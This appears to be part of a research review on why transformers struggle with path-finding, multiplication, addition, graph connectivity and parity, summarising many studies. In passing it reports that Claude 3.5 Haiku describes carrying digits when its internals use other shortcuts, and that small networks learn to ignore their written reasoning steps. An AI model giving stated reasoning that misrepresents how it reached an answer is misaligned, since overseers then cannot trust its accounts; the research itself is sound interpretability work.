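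Frydenlund doubts that the task is about planning. In one experiment, networks had to list the first and last node of every arm before giving the answer. They learned to find the first nodes and the last nodes but usually could not match them up, and only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. Once one end of an arm is written down, finding the other end involves no choice between arms, yet the networks usually failed to do it. The hard part seems to be following several connections without writing down the nodes in between.

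I think Frydenlund's argument is stronger. Standard next-token training can teach the task if the data include shorter problems, and ordinary text is far more varied than a set of identically shaped graphs. But a story might depend on a kind of plan that has no shorter versions in the training data, and neither researcher's experiments address that case.

### Why larger graphs remain hard

None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew. On graphs with branching arms of nine nodes, four of five runs succeeded when there were two arms, but none did when there were three or more. Ranking did best, succeeding in every run with two or three arms of 12 nodes, but in none with five arms.

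Some of these failures may have occurred only because training was limited to 100 million examples. In all five ranking runs with five arms of 12 nodes, accuracy had risen well above chance by the end, and Frydenlund expects such runs would have succeeded with more training. Other methods were still at chance when training stopped.

Longer arms need more layers or a more complicated method, as in the graph-connectivity problems that Ye and colleagues studied. It is less clear why extra arms make learning harder, since the known solutions handle all the arms at once. Another possible reason is that nearer targets and mixed lengths provide only one useful prediction per example, because look-up still gives the rest of the answer. Frydenlund also suggested that the first node is hard to predict because it depends so sensitively on a single token, a property related to the difficulty of parity,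 but found little evidence for this.

Predicting more of the answer at once does not reliably solve the problem. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), networks trained to predict the exact next four tokens failed on graphs with five arms of length five. A network trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens, much as in Frydenlund's ranking method, reached perfect accuracy on the same graphs.

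Intermediate steps alone are not enough either. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on more general graphs, with a practically unlimited supply of examples. The networks learned to search when trained on the right mix of graphs. For each node, they computed the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer expanded these sets, so the search range could grow exponentially with the number of layers.

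However, the networks had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help. These graphs varied in shape and path length, so they already included the shorter problems that path-star graphs lack. A shortage of such problems cannot fully explain the failure on large graphs.

Writing out the search did not overcome the difficulty in Saparov and colleagues' experiments. On path-star graphs, however, Frydenlund's networks learned the task in every run, even with five arms of 12 nodes, when they were trained to write the arm backwards before answering. When they could instead list the arm's nodes in any order before answering, they never settled on the reverse order, and no run succeeded with five arms of nine nodes.

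## Multiplication and addition in language models

In the path-finding task, every node of the answer except the first is easy to predict. The digits of a product also differ in difficulty, as the school method shows for 47 × 86:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | none | 4 × 8 = 32 | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 7 × 6 = 42 |
| Carry from the right | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
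| Running sum | 4 | 40 | 84 | 42 |
| Digit of the answer | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In 47 × 86, the last digit of the answer depends on only one product, 7 × 6. The tens digit depends on three, because 7 × 6 also contributes a carry. The first digit is easy to estimate without these products. The answer must lie between 40 × 80 = 3,200 and 50 × 90 = 4,500, so it starts with 3 or 4.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, measured how much a few digits of the input reveal about each digit of the answer. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about an output digit Y that disappears once the input digits X are known:

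(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For two four-digit numbers, the last digits of both remove all the uncertainty about the last digit of the product. The first digits of both remove 79% of the uncertainty about its first digit, but only 9% of that about its second. No pair of input digits removes more than about 1% for any of the four digits in the middle.

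The rule for the last digit solves an easier subproblem, because it is always right. Guessing the first digit from the two leading digits is closer to using a spurious feature, because those digits don't fully determine it.

GPT-4's errors in 2023 matched this pattern. When it multiplied two four-digit numbers, it almost never got the whole answer right. It got the first digit and the last digit right practically every time, and the first two digits right 99% of the time, but it got both of the last two digits right only 58% of the time. The leading digits of the inputs alone are not enough to get the first two digits of the product right that often, so GPT-4 must have estimated the product's size fairly precisely.

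### Familiar sub-computations

Dziri and colleagues described each multiplication as a computation graph, with a node for every value the school method produces and arrows to each node from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the nodes include the products 63 and 28, the carries and the answer, 343. Longer numbers give larger graphs, and accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew. With a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 98% on two-digit numbers, 56% on three-digit numbers and 3% on four-digit numbers.

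More training did not teach GPT-3 a multiplication method that worked at every size. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, of up to three digits by three digits or four digits by two, it was almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step gave the same result, as did continuing to train long after accuracy had stopped improving.

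Dziri and colleagues counted how often each sub-computation in a test problem, meaning a node of the problem's graph and everything that led to it, occurred in the training data. Sub-computations from problems that GPT-3 answered correctly were much more common in training than those from problems it got wrong. The researchers concluded that the model was matching stored patterns rather than applying a general method.

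The correlation does not establish this. A network gradually learning a general method also trains more on common steps, and should make fewer mistakes on them. These steps may also be easier, for example because they involve fewer carries.

A better test would leave selected sub-computations out of the training data and compare the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on equally difficult ones that remain. A network that depends on stored patterns should fail on nearly all the omitted cases, while one that has learned a general method should do only slightly worse on them than on the cases it was trained on.

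Dziri and colleagues also prove that independent errors accumulate over the steps, so the chance of a correct product tends to zero as the numbers get longer. They acknowledge that transformers can express all the tasks they studied, but the proof does not explain why training leaves such errors in problems of a given size.

### Two networks with the same architecture

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two small transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. Both had two layers with four attention heads each, and both wrote the answer starting from the last digit. The training set had 80,800 problems.

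The first network was trained only on problems and answers. It got about 1% of the answers completely right, even on the training data, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. Neither training more than four times as long nor using 12 layers helped.

The second network's training data also included written working at first. For 12 × 34, this would be 48 + 360, followed by the total, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer were left. This method is called implicit chain of thought. After 13 passes, the network got every test answer right without writing any steps.

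In the final test, the second network had no more computation than the first, so it must have succeeded because of the written steps it saw in training. The architecture can therefore express a solution for four-digit numbers, and the first network failed because ordinary training did not find one.

The first network did learn some digits:

| Digit of the answer, from the right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
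|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products in its column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Products that can affect it | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Learned with ordinary training | Early | Early | Later | No | No | No | No | Early |

The number of products does not fully explain this order. All 16 products can affect the eighth digit, but a rough estimate is usually enough to predict it. The seventh digit has only one product in its column, but predicting it also requires an accurate carry.

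Once the loss on the easy digits was almost zero, all the remaining gradient came from the middle digits, but the network still did not improve on them. As with the first node of a path, a large remaining error was not enough to guide training to the right method.

### Inside the two networks

Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. In the successful network, the middle digits of the answer depended on all the input digits that should affect them. In the other network, some of these dependencies were missing. They could also read the running sums, such as the 84 in the example of 47 × 86, much more accurately from the successful network's internal numbers than from the other network's.

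The attention patterns suggest that the successful network does the calculation in two stages. In the first layer, each attention head usually attends to one digit from each number and stores information about the pair at some position in the text. When the network writes an output digit, the second layer collects the pairs needed for that column and for the carry.

The network's internal representations of the ten digits also form an orderly pattern. Viewed in three dimensions, they lie near the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits at one end, odd digits at the other, and digits that differ by five opposite each other. This arrangement suits arithmetic in which only the last digit of a sum matters. The unsuccessful network had no obvious structure of this kind.

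Most of this evidence is observational, but the researchers' next experiment tested their explanation more directly. They trained the same two-layer architecture on problems and answers, but with an extra loss term that made two attention heads in the second layer predict the running sum for each column. For 47 × 86, the extra targets would be 42, 84, 40 and 4. The total loss was

L = L_answer + λL_sum,

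where L_sum is the average squared error of these predictions and λ sets its weight. The network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written working. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards.

The running sums contain information that the answer leaves out. The answer shows only the 4 of the 84, but the 8 carries into the next column. The extra term supplies an intermediate result that the network would otherwise have to find on its own. Vompa and Tammet's proofs had a similar effect for logic puzzles, as did Frydenlund's shorter problems for path-finding.

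This fix is specific to multiplication and may not always be necessary. Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding layers was not enough with their own data, but more data or a much larger pretrained model might be.

### Multiplication on a grid

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, in which a digit of the answer can depend on digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that these dependencies come from writing the problem as a line of text. The school method needs only neighbouring digits at each step.

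Wei represented two binary numbers as a grid in which the cell in row i and column j holds the product of digit i of one and digit j of the other. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, which adds them up and passes carries along. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. The network, applied repeatedly, multiplied every tested pair correctly at lengths up to 4,096 bits.

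This is a much easier learning problem than Bai and colleagues' task. The grid contains all the products of single digits, and the training data gave the correct next state after every step, so the network did not have to discover the method from final answers. It could also take more steps for longer numbers (4,106 for the longest), whereas a two-layer transformer always has two layers.

For comparison, Wei trained Transformers and Mamba in the same way on the same grids. They learned to predict a single step perfectly but scored 0% on numbers longer than those in training. Wei attributes this to errors that arise when the models apply the step repeatedly to larger grids. An architecture can therefore learn to predict each step of a method and still fail to carry out the whole method.

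For numbers of a fixed length, the difficulty caused by the ordinary layout can be overcome. Wei cites another group that raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining changes such as reversed answers, more layers, balanced data and training on short problems first.

### How language models add

Large language models learn arithmetic mostly from ordinary text, and their methods can differ from those taught in school. Researchers can study these methods with an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model's internal features influence each other and the output. A feature here is a pattern of activity that responds to a recognisable property of the input.

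The graph for 36 + 59 in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main pathways. One works with approximate sizes and includes a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which supports answers near 92. The other works with last digits and includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which supports answers ending in 5. Together, the two pathways favour 95.

The last-digit feature also helps the model with additions that aren't written as sums. One example is predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the model uses the feature for this prediction.

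When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described adding the last digits and carrying the one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a case of a latent shortcut that the model's stated reasoning leaves out. They point out that such an explanation can be coherent and consistent with the answer, so only inspecting the model's internals can expose the omission.

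In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a larger collection of rules in four open models (Pythia, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3). To find the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic, they replaced a part's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to preserve most of its arithmetic performance.

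Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One neuron that matters for 226 − 68 = 158, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular range of inputs. Each neuron slightly raises the score of answers that fit its pattern, or passes information to later layers. The researchers call this collection a bag of heuristics. They matched 91% of the important neurons to types of rule they had defined, although a neuron needed to fit a rule on only about 60% of the relevant problems to count as a match.

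They then switched off neurons to test whether the rules mattered. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy further. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

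In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had slightly more relevant neurons on average, so the errors did not come from a shortage of applicable rules. But those neurons gave the right answer less total support. The models seem to have built up the rules gradually, since Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that Pythia had started with a different method.

### When heuristics amount to an algorithm

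Nikankin and colleagues contrast a bag of heuristics with a robust algorithm. The two differ partly in how well their rules fit together, because school addition also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's two pathways could in principle add exactly. If one pathway always gives the correct last digit and the other's estimate of the sum is always off by less than 5, only one answer fits both, because two different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 leave only 95.

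The method does not extend easily to longer numbers. For two ten-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be within 5 of the correct sum, so making the estimate would be nearly all of the work. The school method avoids this problem by using the same small table in every column and passing a carry to the next.

The same weakness appears sooner in multiplication. A good estimate gives the first few digits of a product and a table gives the last, but neither gives the middle digits. GPT-4's partly correct answers look as if they came from combining the two methods, though nobody had access to the model's internals to check.

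A set of rules can reasonably be called an algorithm for a range of inputs if the rules together select the right answer for every input in that range. To be a general algorithm for addition, the set must also work for longer numbers, given enough steps. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found meet neither condition, because the models still made mistakes on numbers below 1,000.

Their results may also depend on how the models tokenize numbers. These models represent each number up to some limit as a single token, so they do not receive separate digits to add column by column. A model that receives each digit as its own token might learn something closer to the school method.

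Several heuristics might also be parts of one representation. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics research, reports that researchers found three language models that represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. The position along a helix can encode a number's size, and the angle around it can encode a remainder, such as the last digit. A neuron for a range of results and a neuron for even numbers could then be responding to different aspects of the same structure. Such a representation does not guarantee accurate arithmetic. GPT-J has such a helix but scored only 80.5% on two-digit addition.

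### Skipping the written steps

A model's answer may not depend on the working it writes out. Dziri and colleagues found a hint of this when a model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers. Of its correct final answers, 82.3% had at least one error in the written steps. They suggest that the model had memorised some products during its earlier training.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Each example had a problem, one written step and an answer, in the form

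a × b − c → d − c → answer,

where d is the value of a × b. In one experiment, the researchers replaced d with a random number in 10% of the training examples, but corrupted the problem itself in only 1%.

The network first learned to calculate the answer from the written step, which made it right about 90% of the time. It then became very uncertain whenever the problem and the step disagreed. Later it learned to ignore the step and work directly from the problem, which raised its accuracy to about 99%. When the training data contained no errors, the network kept using the written step, probably because one operation is simpler to learn than two.

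Skipping the written step was therefore harder than using it, but the network learned to skip it because the step was less reliable than the problem. When the researchers added another operation to the problem, skipping became even harder, and it took more errors in the written steps before the networks stopped using them.

A further experiment tested whether easy inputs encourage skipping. The problems had the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, computed modulo 38. The researchers singled out problems where c was 0, 2 or 19. If c is 0, the answer is always 0. If c is 19, the answer is either 0 or 19. A factor of 2 narrows the answer less, to 19 possibilities.

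On these problems, the network was more likely to give the right answer after writing a wrong step, and changing the step had less effect on its answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network skipped steps more often when one factor nearly determined the answer.

This conclusion is plausible, but the measurements would appear to support it even if the network never skipped a step. If c is 0, then d × c is 0 whatever d is, so a wrong or altered d cannot change the correct result of the written step. Suppose a network always calculates from the written step, and a tester replaces d with a random number. The network's answer would stay the same in 100% of cases when c is 0, 50% when c is 19 and about 5% when c is 2. If these three values of c are equally common, the average is about 52%, compared with about 8% over all values of c.

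Changing c in the written step would be a better test. If the factor is 0 in the problem but 3 in the step, a network that follows the step should usually give a non-zero answer, while one that skips it should still answer 0. The main experiment does not have this flaw, because any change to d changes the correct result of d − c.

### Current models

GPT-4's score of 3% on four-digit multiplication is weak evidence about today's models. Bai and colleagues note that some newer proprietary models can solve multi-digit multiplications, though possibly by using tools. A model that can run a program can get an exact product for numbers far longer than any in these experiments. A model that writes out the columns also doesn't have to work out all the running sums internally.

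A correct product therefore no longer shows whether a model's weights can do the multiplication in a single pass. To test that, researchers would have to turn off tools, require an immediate answer and score each digit separately. Errors concentrated in the middle digits would suggest that the model still estimates the first digits and uses a look-up table for the last.

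## Graph connectivity and training examples beyond the network's reach

The two-layer transformers in the multiplication experiments could handle four-digit numbers, but nobody knows the length beyond which no choice of weights would work. Ye and colleagues found an almost exact limit of this kind for graph connectivity, so they could divide their training examples into those the network could solve and those it could not, and measure how each group affected the weights.

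The task is to decide whether a path joins each pair of nodes in a graph. Connections work in both directions, and the network gives all its answers at once without writing any intermediate steps.

### Finding paths by multiplying matrices

The network receives the graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per node. An entry is 1 if the two nodes have a direct link and 0 if they do not. Ye and colleagues also put a 1 wherever a node's row meets its own column, as if each node had a link to itself. For four nodes in a chain, 1–2–3–4, the matrix A and its next two powers are:

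| Row | A | A² | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 2 2 1 0 | 4 5 3 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 0 | 2 3 2 1 | 5 7 6 3 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 1 | 1 2 3 2 | 3 6 7 5 |
| 4 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 2 2 | 1 3 5 4 |

The entry of A² in row 1 and column 3 is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in row 1 and column 3 of A: 1×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 + 0×1 = 1. The only nonzero product comes from node 2, the only node linked to both 1 and 3. In general, each entry of Aᵏ counts the k-step routes between two nodes, where a step can also mean staying at the same node.

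The entry for nodes 1 and 4 is 0 in A and A² but 1 in A³, because the nodes are three steps apart. Without the link between 2 and 3, the entry would be 0 in every power of A. So a high enough power of A shows which nodes are connected. The power needed is the graph's diameter, which here means the number of steps in the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes.

### Failure on chains and cliques

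Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of a direct link. They trained it on a billion graphs, using each graph only once. There are more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs of this size, so memorising the training graphs would have helped little with new ones. The network's answers on new random graphs were almost always entirely correct.

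Its score was close to zero on two much simpler kinds of graph. One consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, and the other of two separate cliques of ten nodes, groups in which every node links directly to every other. The researchers tried many training settings and added layers, but none of the networks succeeded on these graphs.

One wrong pair out of 190 made the whole answer wrong, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the network was wrong about most pairs. The failure on cliques is still striking, because every connected pair in a clique already has a direct link and the correct output is therefore identical to the input matrix.

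### How far each layer reaches

To find out what such networks can express, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer. It has only attention layers, and each layer stores its result beside the earlier ones instead of adding it to them, which makes the calculation easier to trace. A layer computes

(1/n) × ReLU(h W hᵀ) h,

where n is the number of nodes, h is the table of information the network has about each node, hᵀ is that table with rows and columns swapped, and W is the layer's weights.

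The table h appears three times in this formula. If h contains Aᵐ, and W is set to pass information through unchanged, the result contains Aᵐ × Aᵐ × Aᵐ = A³ᵐ. The first layer turns A into A³, which is enough for the four-node chain. A second layer produces A⁹ and a third produces A²⁷. With these hand-set weights, a network with L layers gives the right answer on every graph whose diameter is at most 3ᴸ.

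Two nodes in a ten-node chain are at most nine steps apart, which is exactly as far as two layers can reach. Nodes in the same clique are only one step apart. The test graphs are therefore not too hard for the network to express, at least in its simplified form, so this cannot explain either failure.

Ye and colleagues also proved that L layers can't reach any further, on the assumption that no weight is negative. For any such weights, there is a graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1 on which the network makes a mistake. The proof considers two cases:

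- **The network joins two unconnected nodes in some graph.** A small part of that graph is enough to cause the error. The researchers build a new graph from that part and a separate path of 3ᴸ + 1 steps. Without negative weights nothing can cancel the error, so it remains.
- **The network never joins unconnected nodes.** Information about a node can then spread at most three times as far with each layer, so the network misses a connected pair 3ᴸ + 1 steps apart.

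The graphs also have to be large enough to hold both pieces. The researchers show that 23 nodes are enough for two layers, so strictly speaking their proof does not cover the 20-node graphs.

The limit held in practice even though the researchers did not force the trained weights to be non-negative. Simplified networks were at least 99% accurate only for pairs up to 9 steps apart with two layers and up to 27 with three. An ordinary two-layer transformer also reached its limit at 9 steps. This reach can grow at a different rate on other tasks. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that in a step-by-step search, each extra layer doubles how far ahead a transformer can look before each move.

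### Following paths and counting links

The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so the correct answer does not depend on it. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer respects this symmetry and no weight is negative, each layer's weights split into two parts. One part follows paths and the other counts links. In the simplest case, the first layer gives a pair of nodes u and v the score

a × (number of neighbours they share) + b × (number of links of u) × (number of links of v),

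where a and b are the strengths of the two parts. A node counts as its own neighbour here. The researchers did not build this split into the networks they trained, but the weights soon came close to it.

The next table gives both quantities for pairs in the graphs on which the transformer failed:

| Pair | Shared neighbours | Product of link counts |
|---|---|---|
| Same clique | 10 | 100 |
| Different cliques | 0 | 100 |
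| Next to each other in the middle of a chain | 2 | 9 |
| In the middle of different chains | 0 | 9 |

The product is the same whether or not a path exists. In the simplified network, any positive score means "connected", so even a small positive b makes the network predict that the two cliques are connected.

The number of links is a spurious feature. It is useful on random graphs because nodes with many links usually belong to the same large group, but counting links could not have produced the near-perfect scores on its own. Two nodes linked only to each other have the same counts as two nodes that are each attached by a single link to a different part of a large group. The network must also have followed paths, and Ye and colleagues found a mixture of both methods in their trained networks.

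### Why unreachable pairs strengthen the count

Whether b grows during training depends on the balance between connected and unconnected pairs. With the loss function in Ye and colleagues' theory, each unconnected pair pushes b down with a strength of 1, and each connected pair pushes it up with a strength of (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability the network gives to the pair being connected. Each strength is multiplied by how much a change in b would affect that pair's score.

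At first the network gives a low probability p to most connected pairs, so both a and b grow. In a one-layer network, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. Path-following then raises p for the pairs within reach. At p = 0.99, a connected pair pushes b up with a strength of about 0.01. But path-following can't raise p for a connected pair that is too far apart. If p stays at 0.01, that pair pushes b up with a strength of 99 and can outweigh dozens of unconnected pairs.

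The path-following part of the weights gives a score of zero both to a pair ten steps apart and to a pair with no path between them. If the network relies on link counts to label the distant pairs as connected, it also tends to mislabel unconnected pairs with similar counts. The network therefore can't simply use path-following for near pairs and link-counting for far ones. As a result, training graphs that the network cannot solve can cause errors on graphs that it can.

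If the training data contain no paths beyond the network's reach, a pair is unconnected whenever the network finds no path. Link counts then add no further information, and training on unconnected pairs pushes b towards zero.

Ye and colleagues' theorem is narrower than this explanation. It shows that a graph pushes b up if the whole graph is connected and its diameter exceeds the limit. But the 20-node training graphs had, on average, about four nodes with no links, so few of these graphs were connected. In disconnected graphs, some pairs push b up and others push it down, and the theorem does not establish which effect is larger.

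The loss function is also unusual, because the upward push is almost unlimited when p is close to zero. With ordinary cross-entropy, the push from any pair never exceeds 1 in strength. Each push has the same direction under both losses, but the relative strengths of the pushes can differ.

A later analysis with a different loss function supports the same general idea. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied a network that applies one attention layer repeatedly. They trained it to minimise the squared error and proved that its output becomes a mixture of a path-following part and a uniform part that connects every pair equally. After the number of repetitions used in training, the weight on the path-following part is

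κ/(κ + δ),

where κ is the average number of separate groups in a training graph, minus one, and δ is the error left by path-following. If δ is zero, the network relies entirely on paths. If κ is 1 and δ is 0.25, the weight on paths is 0.8, and the other 0.2 goes to treating everything as connected.

More repetitions then make this bias worse. If the network was trained with two repetitions and runs for four, the weight on paths falls from 0.8 to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Yang and colleagues observed the resulting errors in a network trained with three repetitions on separate four-node paths. With six repetitions, it solved a graph of two separate 16-node paths. It missed connections when run for fewer repetitions and treated the two paths as connected when run for more.

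### Training only on graphs within reach

If unreachable pairs strengthen the link count, removing them from the training data should help. Ye and colleagues first tested this on simplified one-layer networks, which have a reach of three steps. They trained the networks on eight-node graphs of limited diameter.

Networks trained on graphs with a diameter of at most two solved separate chains of length two but failed on chains of length three. With a limit of three, they did well on both, but with a limit of four, they struggled on both. So adding graphs that were one step too long made the networks worse even on chains of length two. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because otherwise longer training paths should help, or at least do no harm.

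With the limit at three, the path-following part came to make up nearly all of the weights (measured by their squared size). Including a small share of graphs beyond the limit in the training data did little harm. The networks still solved the separate chains perfectly as long as path-following made up roughly 90% of the weights.

The same change worked for the ordinary two-layer transformer. When Ye and colleagues trained it only on 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most nine, it learned to solve the two ten-node chains and did better on the two cliques. The architecture and test graphs had not changed, so the original failure came from what the network had learned from its training data.

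Leaving out whole graphs changes the number of unreachable pairs, but it may also change how well link counts predict the answer in the remaining graphs. A cleaner experiment would keep every graph and omit from the loss only the pairs more than nine steps apart. If the network then solved the chains and cliques, the unreachable pairs themselves would be the likely cause.

The improved network is still not a general solution. If it detects paths of up to nine steps and treats every other pair as unconnected, it will misclassify 55 of the 190 pairs in a single chain of 20 nodes. Restricting the training data makes the network reliable within its reach but does not extend that reach.

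### Why more layers did not help

The failure of the deeper networks is harder to explain. By the formula, a three-layer network can reach 27 steps. The shortest path between two connected nodes in a 20-node graph is at most 19 steps, so no connected pair in the training data is beyond that network's reach. If pairs beyond the network's reach were the only cause of the problem, adding a layer should have fixed it.

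Ye and colleagues' second condition is that the training data must include graphs at the limit of the network's reach. The one-layer networks trained on paths of up to two steps, for example, did not learn to follow paths of three. No path in a 20-node graph comes near the 27-step limit of a three-layer network. But this condition mainly explains why a network fails on paths longer than those in its training data. It does not explain a failure on cliques, where every path has one step.

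One possible explanation is that ordinary transformers can have negative weights. In the simplified theory, any positive score counts as a connection, so link-counting constantly causes errors that training can correct. An ordinary transformer could subtract a threshold, so that only pairs with many links count as connected. Link-counting would then cause fewer errors on random graphs, and training would do less to remove it. The model would still treat the two cliques as connected, because their nodes have far more links than most nodes in the training graphs. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

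Extra depth can also make training harder. Starting from the same weights, Yang and colleagues' networks reached the best solution when trained with up to four repetitions, but with six or eight their loss stayed close to its initial value. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the networks learned a method, but it failed on unfamiliar graphs.

Unreachable training examples are therefore a well-supported cause of the two-layer network's failure, but probably not the only reason that transformers count links.

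### When the limit is unknown

Researchers can sort training examples this way only if they know roughly where the limit lies, and general theorems are usually too loose to locate it. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) constructs transformers that solve connectivity with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. For 20 nodes, its construction needs 28 layers. Treating that as the limit would lead to the wrong conclusion that two-layer networks should not train on such graphs at all.

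*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) instead measures the limit for a transformer that repeats its layers and has to decide whether a path leads from one node to another. After training on paths of one to five steps, the network needed at least as many repetitions as the path had steps. With one repetition too few, its accuracy fell to chance. It also solved every test question with paths of up to eight steps, but failed at ten unless the researchers made the network wider.

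This kind of measurement shows how far the network's learned method reaches, which may be less than the best weights would allow. Here each repetition added about one step, whereas each layer in Ye and colleagues' construction triples the distance. The limit is also not always sharp. On another task in the same paper, accuracy declined gradually as the problems became deeper.

Ye and colleagues' experiment with different diameters suggests a more direct approach that needs no theorem. Researchers can train the same architecture several times, each time allowing slightly harder examples, and look for the point where adding harder examples lowers accuracy on easier ones. This requires a reasonable measure of difficulty and test examples on which the suspected cue leads to the wrong answer. Both are hard to find for ordinary text. For example, a question might take three steps of reasoning for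 a model that derives every fact, but only one for a model that has stored an intermediate result.

The explanation also does not apply to every task. For example, the logic puzzles on which BERT failed were all within its architecture's reach.

Examples that are too hard can also have a different effect if no cue helps with them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two chains of nodes, in which a transformer has to name the last node of the chain containing a given starting node. The transformer can write intermediate steps, but training rewards only the final answer. The chains have the same length and the node names are random, so there is no obvious cue to exploit.

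Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that if enough training examples start near the end of the chain, a simplified transformer learns to follow it and can then follow longer chains too. Without such examples, it learns almost nothing even after extremely long training. Experiments with Qwen language models on mathematical problems also suggested that easier examples are important. These results are a reason to control the difficulty of training data, but they do not show that hard problems teach language models shortcuts.

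A limited network can also get stuck on a shortcut. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), some one-layer transformers scored at least 90% on examples where a shortcut worked and at most 20% where it gave the wrong answer, throughout 15,000 training epochs. Two-layer transformers often abandoned the shortcut. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation, but one-layer networks may simply be harder to train on that task.

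Which examples to leave out depends on whether the model can write out its reasoning. A question that is too hard for a model to answer in a single pass may be easy if the model can write intermediate steps, so removing it from the training data could be a waste. The risk of learning a shortcut is greatest when a model trains on hard questions but has to answer immediately. To test whether such questions cause shortcuts in language models, researchers could train copies of one model to give immediate answers to questions with up to two, three, four or more steps. If adding longer questions lowered accuracy on two-step questions with a misleading cue, but not when the model could write out its steps, the longer questions would probably be causing the shortcut.

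## Parity and the real limits of transformer expressiveness

In the graph experiments, the number of layers set a real limit on how far a network could follow a path. Researchers looking for similar limits in transformers have paid particular attention to parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any one digit reverses the answer.

Knowing only part of a random string doesn't help you predict its parity. Even if you know 99 of 100 digits, both answers are equally likely. A network therefore can't rely on a cue in a few of the digits, so a failure on parity must have some other explanation. The obvious candidate is a lack of expressiveness.

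### What researchers have proved

Hahn (2019) gave the first proof of a limit in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. It covers transformers with hard attention, in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. Hahn showed how to fix a small share of the digits so that they attract the heads' attention, one layer after another. The output then depends on a bounded number of the remaining digits, however long the string is. In a long enough string, some of these remaining digits have no effect on the output, so the network must get parity wrong.

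Hahn's result for real transformers is weaker because they use soft attention, which averages over many positions. Changing one digit in a string of n digits changes their output by an amount proportional to 1/n. The network can still be right every time, but its confidence falls towards 50% as the strings grow. Hahn noted that proving an equally strong limit on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

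Theorists describe the broader limit using the circuit class TC0, the set of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. These circuits include threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum exceeds a set value. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reviews proofs that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. These proofs typically assume that the network's numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

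The strongest example of a task beyond this limit is tracking rearrangements. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the network must read a list of instructions such as "swap the first two" and give the final order. If TC0 is smaller than a class called NC1, as theorists widely believe, no fixed-depth transformer can do this for lists of every length.

Parity, however, is in TC0. The first layer of one circuit for parity has a gate for "at least one 1", another for "at least two", and so on. The second layer adds their outputs with alternating signs. For a string with three ones, this gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and for a string with four ones, it gives 0.

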